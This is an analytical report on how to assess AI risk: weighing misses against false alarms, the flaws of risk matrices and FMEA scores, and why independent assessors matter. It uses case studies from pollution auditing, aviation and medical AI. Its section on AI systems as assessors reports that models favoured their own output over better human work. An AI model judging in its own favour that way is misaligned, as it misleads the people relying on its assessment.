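The harm done by a miss also depends on how much an earlier response would have helped. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two harms are equally bad, a doctor should prescribe the drug only to patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, a flag does less good in a clinic where no doctor is free to see the patient.

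### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, expresses the same comparison in correctly identified cases. For *n* cases and a threshold *t*:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last factor is the exchange rate turned upside down. At a threshold of 1% it is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel one correct flag. Tool A correctly flags 950 urgent messages and Tool B 990, which gives:

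- Tool A: 0.0095 − 0.0198 / 99 = 0.0093
- Tool B: 0.0099 − 0.0495 / 99 = 0.0094

Over 100,000 messages, A is worth as much as finding 930 urgent messages a year with no false alarms, and B as much as finding 940. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold. At the 9% threshold, A is worth 752 messages and B 495.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can see which tool is better at their own exchange rate. The curves for A and B cross at a threshold of about 1.3%, which corresponds to the break-even exchange rate of 74. Net benefit and expected cost always rank the two tools in the same order.

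Common accuracy scores have a fixed weighting of misses against false alarms built in. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and warn against 15 of them, including F1, a popular score that combines the share of emergencies found with the share of flags that are correct. F1 is 0.48 for Tool A and 0.29 for Tool B. Tool A would score higher even if every missed message killed a patient, because the F1 formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight.

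Vickers and colleagues also argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant. Someone rushing home would take the bus route that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35, without waiting for more data. The argument is persuasive for a choice between two tools that are equally easy to install. It is less persuasive if the network already uses one of them because, as they acknowledge, the simple calculation leaves out the time and effort of switching.

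### Risk matrices

For many hazards, nobody has counts like these. Organisations then often use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority such as low, medium or high to each combination of likelihood and severity. Khlaaf's version for AI combines her four severity categories with five levels of frequency. Her template puts the skin cancer classifier in cell 2B, which means critical severity and probable frequency.

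*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix, which rates hazards by severity and likelihood, can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

A four-cell grid is enough to show this. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. A hazard that is low on both scales is rated low, and one that is high on only one scale is rated medium. Suppose also that severe hazards are rarer, so that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75.

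| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Between the two extremes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

The hazard rated low is more than twice as large. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium is smaller than every hazard rated low, so an organisation would set better priorities by tossing a coin than by following the ratings. As Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, it is realistic to assume that severe hazards are rarer, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

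*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated on a grid from an older edition of the US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The first gets a medium rating and the second a high rating, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

A matrix also cannot add up risks. If the clinic network lists missed heart attacks, missed strokes and missed sepsis in separate rows instead of a single "missed emergency" row, each may get a lower rating because it is rarer, although patients face the same total danger.

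#### Multiplying ranks

Some organisations give each level of severity and likelihood a number and multiply the two. This goes wrong when the levels stand for steps of unequal size. For example, if each step up on either scale means ten times more, ranks 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

| Hazard | Severity rank | Frequency rank | Product of ranks | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
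| Rare disaster | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Occasional moderate harm | 3 | 2 | 6 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |

Multiplying the ranks puts the moderate harm first, although the rare disaster does ten times as much damage. On scales like these, the assessor should add the ranks instead, which correctly places the disaster, at 6, above the moderate harm, at 5. According to Krisper, the car industry's method for rating hazards in vehicle electronics adds its scores.

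The risk priority number in failure mode and effects analysis has a similar problem. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 192, the first with a severity of 3 and the second with 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second. The three ten-point scales have 1,000 combinations but produce only 120 different scores.

In the failure table for the message tool, a reply that the patient never sees scores 128, and a correct flag that a nurse dismisses scores 126. One more point for difficulty of detection would raise the dismissed flag to 144, above the unseen reply. The score at which a team has to act is just as uncertain. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospitals, lists cut-offs from 65 to 212.5, although the studies did not all use the same scale. The network would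 act on three of its four failures with the lowest cut-off and on one with the highest.

The joint handbook of the German and North American car industries has replaced the risk priority number, which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection, with an "action priority". The new measure gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Under the old method, two failures could both score 240 even though one could kill a customer and the other would only annoy them (Quality Digest, 2020). An older rule had already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. Healthcare has been slower to change. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* still multiplies the three scores and describes the result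 as allowing "objective comparison across risks".

#### The defence of matrices

Few defenders of risk matrices dispute the mathematical objections to them. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) values the matrices because they keep a workshop on track and promote discussion, which he considers sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Shebl and colleagues found some support for this in hospitals. Their two teams correctly mapped the main steps in using two antibiotics, although the scores were unreliable and neither team listed omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often.

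Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, and a matrix should perform worst on data with this pattern. On the real data, the matrix still separated medium risks from low ones, although the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers could reproduce Cox's reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the same pattern. They conclude that a matrix may inform a decision but should not determine it.

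A good discussion does not require a matrix, however. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. Labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped when each level stood for a fivefold increase. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) reports that assessors gave the same leisure hazards vastly different ratings even after long reflection, because of differences in worldview that they seldom acknowledged. A workshop would have to discuss those differences openly to be of much use. The clinic network could reasonably use a matrix as an agenda for a meeting about faulty updates or lost replies, but a matrix would be a poor way to choose between A and B, because the network has numbers for both.

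### A benchmark that weights errors by harm

HALF, the bias benchmark by Mekky and colleagues, weights results in its severe, moderate and mild tiers by 3, 2 and 1. A model's total score is the weighted average of its scores on 12 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means less bias.

Mekky and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and report that the weighting changes the ranking substantially. GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fifth in their table, largely because it did badly on medical questions and on one of the two mental health datasets. But their unweighted scores do not match the plain average of the 12 results printed beside them. The table lists the five highest-scoring models, with that average calculated separately.

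| Model | Published unweighted score | Plain average of the 12 results | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.33 (1st) | 60.9 (1st) | 60.66 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.34 (2nd) | 48.6 (5th) | 47.55 (5th) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.79 (3rd) | 52.7 (4th) | 52.06 (4th) |
| o4-mini | 54.60 (4th) | 55.5 (3rd) | 58.46 (2nd) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.55 (5th) | 56.6 (2nd) | 57.91 (3rd) |

Compared with ranking by the plain average, applying the harm weights only swaps o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and two small models near the bottom with each other. GPT-4.1 is fifth either way. The large reshuffle therefore seems to come from how the unweighted column was calculated rather than from the weights.

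The weights have little effect, which is unsurprising because half of the datasets are in the severe tier. Tripling their weight raises their share of the total only from 50% to 67%. The 3:1 ratio is also much smaller than the 24:1 ratio that Wu and colleagues used for severe and mild medical errors. If only the severe datasets counted, o4-mini would overtake Claude 4, with 64.3 against 59.5.

Even a well-chosen average can hide the result that matters to a particular buyer. Claude 4 ranks first overall but scores only 0.28 out of 1 on legal judgment, where LLaMA 8B, which ranks last overall, scores 0.78. That score alone is not a good reason for a court to choose LLaMA 8B, because the LLaMA models were much less accurate on the legal cases and may have been about equally poor for every group.

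### Who sets the exchange rate and who bears the errors

Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are value judgments and invite users to change them. Doctors also differ widely in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries would accept thresholds from 5% to 40% for major ovarian surgery. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary operations, and at 40% as much as one and a half. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, the researchers chose the range of thresholds themselves. Their range implies that a missed cancer is between 2.3 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to an expert.

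Part of this disagreement is factual. The clinic network can measure how often a missed message leads to serious harm and how long a false alarm takes, but not how many hours of a nurse's time one patient's recovery is worth. It could ask patients, nurses and doctors that question separately and check whether their answers fall on the same side of 74. If they do, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If patients say 300 and managers say 30, the network has to decide whose answer counts, and should do so openly.

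A low answer is tempting for the managers because they see the cost of false alarms in the staffing budget every month, while a year with Tool A may well pass without any visible injury. Patients bear the harm from misses, and most of the burden of false alarms falls on nurses and on patients whose messages wait while a nurse handles the alarms.

An expected cost also does not show which patients' messages are missed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 urgent messages come from people writing in a second language, and Tool A misses 25 of these and 25 of the other 900. Its miss rate is 25% for the first group and under 3% for the second, but its total cost is the same as if the misses were spread evenly. The skin cancer classifier in Khlaaf's template has this fault, because its training data did not properly represent people with darker skin. The network should calculate the cost for each group as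 well as the total.

### Adding up harms or setting limits

Adding up harms and benefits assumes that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users saves each of them one minute and causes one death. The time saved comes to about 1,900 years, more than 47 times the 40 years that the dead person might have lived. In a simple sum, the chatbot's benefit would exceed its harm, even though no user would notice the minute. Giving a death more weight does not solve this, since the time saved by a service with more users could still outweigh it.

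People who favour adding up harms and benefits can reply that everyone accepts such trades. A country that lets cars drive faster than walking pace accepts some deaths to save many people time. But most road users share both the danger and the convenience. The objection to adding up harms and benefits is much more serious when one group gains and another is harmed, as with the patients who write in a second language.

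A fixed limit rules out certain harms whatever the benefit. The car industry's old rule for severities of 9 and 10 was such a limit, although it required attention and did not forbid the design. The consultancy PrimaTech gives the example of an industrial site where no individual's risk of death may exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. This protects the worker nearest the hazard, whose higher risk could be hidden by an average over the whole site.

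Fixed limits can exclude the better option. Van Calster and colleagues see no decision-analytic basis for a rule such as "find at least 90% of cancers", because meeting it could require very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises. Suppose the clinic network requires a tool that finds 98% of urgent messages, and a third tool finds 97.9% with only 1,000 false alarms. The network would have to reject the third tool and could accept Tool B, even though B gets 5,950 penalty points and the third tool 3,100 if a miss counts as 100 false alarms. B would be the better choice only if a miss counted as more than about 359 false alarms. A program that flagged every message would also meet the requirement, because it would miss no urgent ones.

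Limits above zero also implicitly set how much preventing harm is worth. Whoever chose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 20,000 presumably thought the safer limit would cost too much. A limit of zero avoids this judgement, but it is seldom achievable and can itself cause harm. If three patients a year are seriously harmed under the present arrangement, rejecting Tool B because it might harm one patient every five years would leave more people injured.

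These objections are strong against a limit on a tool's error rate but weaker against a limit on what happens to people. A limit that the network sets before it sees the results is harder to manipulate than an exchange rate that someone can adjust until their preferred tool wins. The two approaches can work together, as they do in the five industries Touzet and colleagues examined. The network could require that no group of patients be worse off than it is now, then choose the cheapest tool that meets this condition. If nurses now miss 10% of urgent messages from people writing in a second language, Tool A, which misses 25%, would fail however many hours it saved.

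## Whether the assessor should be independent of the deploying team

The clinic network's choice depends on what share of missed messages the nurses catch and what share of the patients whose messages they don't catch come to serious harm. A manager who estimates these shares at 80% and 10% expects Tool A to cause one serious harm a year, while a sceptic who estimates them at 40% and 30% expects nine. Until the network has measured either share, both can defend their estimates, and the manager, who wants a tool running by spring, has a reason to prefer the lower result.

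An independent reviewer is an assessor who has no part in building or deploying the system and no stake in its approval. Few assessors fully meet this definition, because a person can be independent in some respects but not others.

### Four kinds of independence

| Kind | What it requires | How a reviewer of Tool A could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The deploying team cannot give the reviewer orders or affect their career | The reviewer's manager is also in charge of installing the tool |
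| Payment | The reviewer's income does not depend on the result | The network hires a consultancy that hopes to assess its next tool too |
| Method and information | The reviewer chooses the tests and can obtain the evidence | The reviewer sees only the test results that the vendor selected |
| Stake in the outcome | The reviewer gains nothing from approval or rejection | The reviewer owns shares in the vendor or hopes to work there |

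A university researcher with no financial ties may still have to rely on the vendor's summary, while an auditor employed by the network may have full access to the messages and a manager who doesn't care which tool is chosen. It isn't obvious which of them would produce the better assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes outside assessors who test a developer's safety conclusions with a different method from those who lend the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment. A developer that brings in a toxicologist to design a test gains knowledge, but this does not make its assessment independent.

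The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, recommends matching the assessor's degree of independence to the goal of the assessment (CDT, 2025). People who know the clinic's software are well placed to draw up a first list of hazards, but a statement to patients that the tool is safe needs backing from someone more independent of the deploying team.

### How safety standards set the distance

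The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The standard sets a minimum level of independence between the people who develop a system and the people who assess its safety. It requires more independence when the worst consequence of a failure is more severe.

| Consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
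|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A separate person or department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

Where the table offers two options, the company should choose the more distant one if the technology is new, the design is complex or the company has little experience with similar systems. A second table in the standard uses the same steps for safety integrity levels, which rate how reliable a safety function must be on a scale from 1 to 4. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the highest level in the system determines how distant the assessor must be.

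By this rule, a single network would need at least a separate person to assess Tool A, and probably a separate department because the technology is new. But if 60 networks receive the same faulty update and 180 patients are seriously harmed, the assessor should come from a separate organisation.

A separate organisation has its own management and resources, but the company that needs the assessment may still choose and pay it. Intertek (2026) advises companies to plan for an independent assessor from the start, because adding one late causes delays and rework. This advice is probably sound, but Intertek has a financial interest in it because it sells such assessments.

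The equivalent standard for cars, ISO 26262, rates hazards from A to D. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, manufacturers need an assessment for the higher ratings. At C the assessor must come from a different team, and at D from a different department or organisation.

ISO 26262, the car standard, also closes a loophole. If the hazard rating determines how independent the assessor must be, a team that rates a hazard too low may also get a less independent assessor. The standard therefore requires someone from a different department or organisation to review the hazard rating itself, however low it is. An AI policy that requires outside review only for "high-risk" systems has the same loophole if the deploying team decides which systems are high-risk.

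### The argument for separation

The standards record what engineers consider prudent, which is not the same as evidence that a distant assessor does better. The argument behind them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The deploying team gains from a low risk rating.
2. The evidence usually leaves room for more than one rating.
3. Within that room, the gain pushes the rating down.
4. Separating the assessor from the team removes more bias than it costs in knowledge.
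5. Therefore someone outside the team should carry out the assessment, or at least settle the rating.

#### What a team gains

Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that a high rating can delay a launch or oblige the team to pay for more safeguards. But a rating that is too low can also hurt the team, since an accident may cost it money and damage its reputation. This risk discourages underrating most when accidents are frequent and easy to trace. It may have less effect on the team deploying Tool A, because the tool could cause no serious harm in its first year, and the manager who approved it may have changed jobs by the second.

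Large potential losses do not guarantee caution either. Murphy and Matthews mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in an hour because of a faulty algorithm, and the property company Zillow, which lost $304 million when its algorithm overvalued homes. They blame subjective risk ratings for these losses, but the losses alone do not show how either company had rated the risk.

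#### How much room there is

Raters can defend two different severity ratings for the same skin cancer classifier, so assessors often have plenty of room for judgment. Murphy and Matthews try to reduce that room by breaking likelihood and impact into 64 factors that someone can check. For example, the assessor asks whether the team has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how often earlier incidents occurred, rather than how likely a biased result is.

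This would help even if the deploying team did its own assessment, because an outsider could verify the answers later. But someone still has to decide how much each factor counts. A team could also choose a bias test that the system was sure to pass, then truthfully report that it had tested for bias.

#### Whether a stake moves the rating

Murphy and Matthews cite research on optimism bias, which leads people to underestimate the chance of failure, and anchoring, which draws their estimates towards the first number they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a famous example of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

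Independence does not protect a reviewer from anchoring, because anchoring does not depend on having a stake in the outcome. A reviewer who reads "likelihood: low" in the deploying team's report already has an anchor. A simple remedy is for the reviewer to write down a rating before seeing the team's.

Better evidence on whether a stake in the outcome biases assessors comes from a study of forensic experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the risk posed by the same offenders, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the scale that left more to their judgement. The experts had not chosen their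 side, so the difference could not have arisen because lenient experts sought out the defence.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that they hire and pay. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when plants no longer hire or pay their auditors.

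The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors worked for separate firms, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

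The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For 233 of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

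The other 240 plants kept the old system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of the particle readings as above the limit, while the repeat measurements showed 59% above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

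This is strong evidence that having a stake in the result distorts an assessor's reports, and that an assessor from a separate organisation may be no better when the assessed company chooses and pays them. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

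Estimates of the worst harm an AI could cause are harder to check than pollution readings. A pollution reading has a correct value, which a second team can measure within days. The clinic network could likewise have a second team measure its catch rate, or have other doctors re-rate a random sample of old messages. But nobody can remeasure how many patients a faulty update might harm in some future year, so an assessor who underestimates that risk is unlikely to be found out.

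### The flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". US aviation rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion.

The rating relied on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without simulating the faulty sensor reading that could trigger MCAS or the alarms that reading would also set off. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

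Boeing had a commercial interest in a low rating, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A US House of Representatives committee reports in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic, yet the low rating remained.

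This evidence fits the argument for separation, but it does not show that commercial pressure caused the rating. Engineers can sincerely expect too much of pilots, and the FAA accepted similar assumptions about how quickly pilots react. An outside estimate also did not prevent the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying.

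### An outside check of a sepsis model

Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. Epic had reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it in 76% to 83% of comparisons. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so in 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

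Epic's interest in a good result may not explain the whole difference between the two evaluations, because they used different patients and definitions of sepsis. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), also from Michigan, reported that Epic's model ranked patients correctly just 53% of the time when only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture were counted. Some of the model's apparent skill had come from detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

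The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic but not of the hospital. They could use its patients' records because they worked there. Outsiders without access to those records could not have done the study, however impartial they were.

### Bias against knowledge

An outsider can also miss a problem that insiders would know how to look for. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* describes an example from 2023, when the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested Anthropic's models. To stay impartial, the testers told the company little about their approach. Anthropic later concluded that sharing more information with them beforehand could have helped them find more worrying behaviour.

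Whether separation is worth its drawbacks depends on the size of the two errors. Suppose the nurses catch 60% of Tool A's missed messages. A member of the deploying team typically overestimates this rate by 20 percentage points, with a random error of 5 points on top. An outside reviewer has no bias but knows the clinics less well and has a random error of 15 points. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared random error.

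| Who estimates the catch rate | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team member | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| One outside reviewer | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Four team members, averaged | 20 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| Four outside reviewers, averaged | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the team's bias were 10 points instead of 20, a single team member would have a total error of 11.2, lower than a single outsider's. Four outsiders would still do better than four team members, because averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias.

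Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment to measure the bias of teams that deploy AI. The Gujarat results make a large bias plausible where the assessed party controls the money, so the fourth premise is reasonable when the stakes are high, but unproven.

The network can get both knowledge and impartiality by dividing the work. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. In the clinic network, the nurses and software staff could list the ways the tool can fail, and a department not involved in the project could decide the ratings.

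Too much outside scrutiny might make insiders less candid. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration supports independent evaluation, but its *Independent Evaluations* acknowledges that pressure on companies to open their internal reviews may discourage rigorous self-examination. For example, a nurse who expects the vendor's lawyers to read every note may leave out a doubt. The network could keep early drafts private and give the reviewer the final list and the evidence behind it.

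### Assessors whom the assessed company chooses and pays

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many organisations that assess general-purpose AI are small and can become financially dependent on the companies whose models they test. It proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, oversee their firms, pay for audits out of industry fees and decide which auditor assesses which company. Random assignment and a central fund were two of the four changes tested in Gujarat, so the proposal has better experimental support than most. It would be stronger if the clearinghouse also repeated some audits without warning.

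The fees would be opt-in, which is a weakness. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out, and one that dislikes its results might leave. Companies would need a reason to join and stay, such as hospitals refusing to buy from companies outside the scheme.

Assigning auditors also does not remove their other conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the employment check in these conditions for missing evaluators who recently worked for a developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer pending. He adds that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man is evaluating his sister's company when she offers him a job at four times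 his salary. The man also worries that the company will stop inviting him to test its models if his report is critical.

These gaps could let a conflict of interest go unnoticed, but they don't show that one has distorted a particular evaluation. Companies or regulators could close some of them by requiring evaluators to disclose recent jobs and job offers and to wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed. The fear of losing access is harder to remove while companies decide who gets it. An assessor that can survive without access is in a better position. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that the organization would survive losing its official ties with AI developers, though the loss would be unwelcome.

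### Access, expertise and shared blind spots

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology names quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main problems in the market for outside assessment. Contracts can deal with part of the access problem. The clinic network could refuse to sign unless the vendor agrees to let a reviewer test the tool on messages the vendor has not seen, and to tell the network about every update.

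Assessors' expertise takes time to build. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* recommends more investment in training, including in applied statistics, because demand for people who can do this work far exceeds supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether turning it into a profession would help. Meanwhile, ready-made tools may allow less experienced assessors to do a decent job. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers an interview guide, a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, a scoring guide for both the process and its results, and a report template.

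Assessors who all use the same standard tool may overlook the same hazard. If a checklist covers missed messages but not drafted replies, ten independent reviews based on it would all miss the hazard of a drafted reply that wrongly reassures a patient with sepsis. Accreditation could have a similar effect if it rewards everyone for the same training. The network could reduce this risk by giving one reviewer the standard template and asking another to work without it, reasoning backwards from a patient's death.

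CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. CDT identifies eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to work. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests which reliably measure what an assessor wants to know are still notoriously hard to build, a problem that making the assessor independent does not solve.

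Someone also has to act on the findings. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat experiment supports her view. The regulator there had a record of punishing polluters, and about one in ten plants had lost their water or electricity connection in the year before the study. If the regulator had ignored the honest audits, the plants would have had little reason to install filters.

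### The people affected

Patients also have a stake in the clinic network's decision, though it differs from the managers'. Missed messages harm them, but they benefit if a tool gets them a faster answer. They are not neutral, so the network should not present a patient panel as an independent review. The panel is useful because of what patients know and because they challenge ratings that suit everyone else.

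A patient might point out that people with chest pain often write at night, or that she stopped writing to the clinic after one alarming phone call. An accuracy test would reveal neither problem. Affected people can also draw attention to harms that experts overlook. Broadband Breakfast reports CDT's concern that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit to a faulty system would be unlikely to overlook those harms.

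Patients cannot estimate how often the tool fails, so the network should give them that figure in plain form, such as "50 of 1,000 urgent messages missed", before asking them to rate the harm and point out missing hazards.

If the managers pick the panel, they may prefer agreeable members, just as they might when choosing an auditor. The patients whom Tool A serves worst, those who write in a second language, are also probably the least likely to volunteer. A patients' organisation could choose the members instead, and the network could pay them and provide interpreters. Whenever the network overrules the panel, it should have to explain why in writing.

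### AI systems as assessors

AI systems might ease the shortage of experts. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that language models do part of a system-theoretic process analysis while people oversee the critical steps. They hope this would lead more developers to do hazard analysis, which few do now because it takes so much time and experience.

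In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to apply the same method to an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT's analyses were not reliable enough without human help, but with a carefully designed procedure they could be better than those of human experts. The models in that study are several generations old, so newer ones may need less help.

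Rating hazards is a different task from listing them. The language model that graded advice in the NOHARM benchmark only applied physicians' severity ratings, so its results do not show whether a model can judge for itself how bad a new kind of harm would be.

Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. These tasks were not hazard analyses, but the result is a reason not to let a model that has drafted a list of hazards decide whether the nurses' list is better. A different assessor should compare the two lists without knowing who wrote which.

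A model used as an assessor isn't independent of the deploying team, even though it has no salary to protect, because the team chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what it reads. The team can also rerun the model until it gives a milder rating. Suppose a model rates a hazard as severe in 70% of runs and as moderate in the rest. A team that runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one moderate rating to put in the report. This is like shopping for a lenient auditor, but much cheaper. To prevent it, someone outside the team should fix the instructions in advance, run the model and keep every result.

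The reviewing model should also be as different as possible from the system under review, because two copies of the same model will probably make the same mistakes.

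## Who does the assessment in government, banking and medicine

If the invented clinic network belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, someone there would have to write an impact assessment of Tool A, a colleague review it, and an official sign to accept the risk. In England, a clinician trained in risk management would have to examine the tool's hazards. A US bank that used a similar tool to sort customer complaints would be subject only to guidance, which it could depart from without criticism.

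### US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its risk requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include decisions about jobs, credit, housing, public services and health. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

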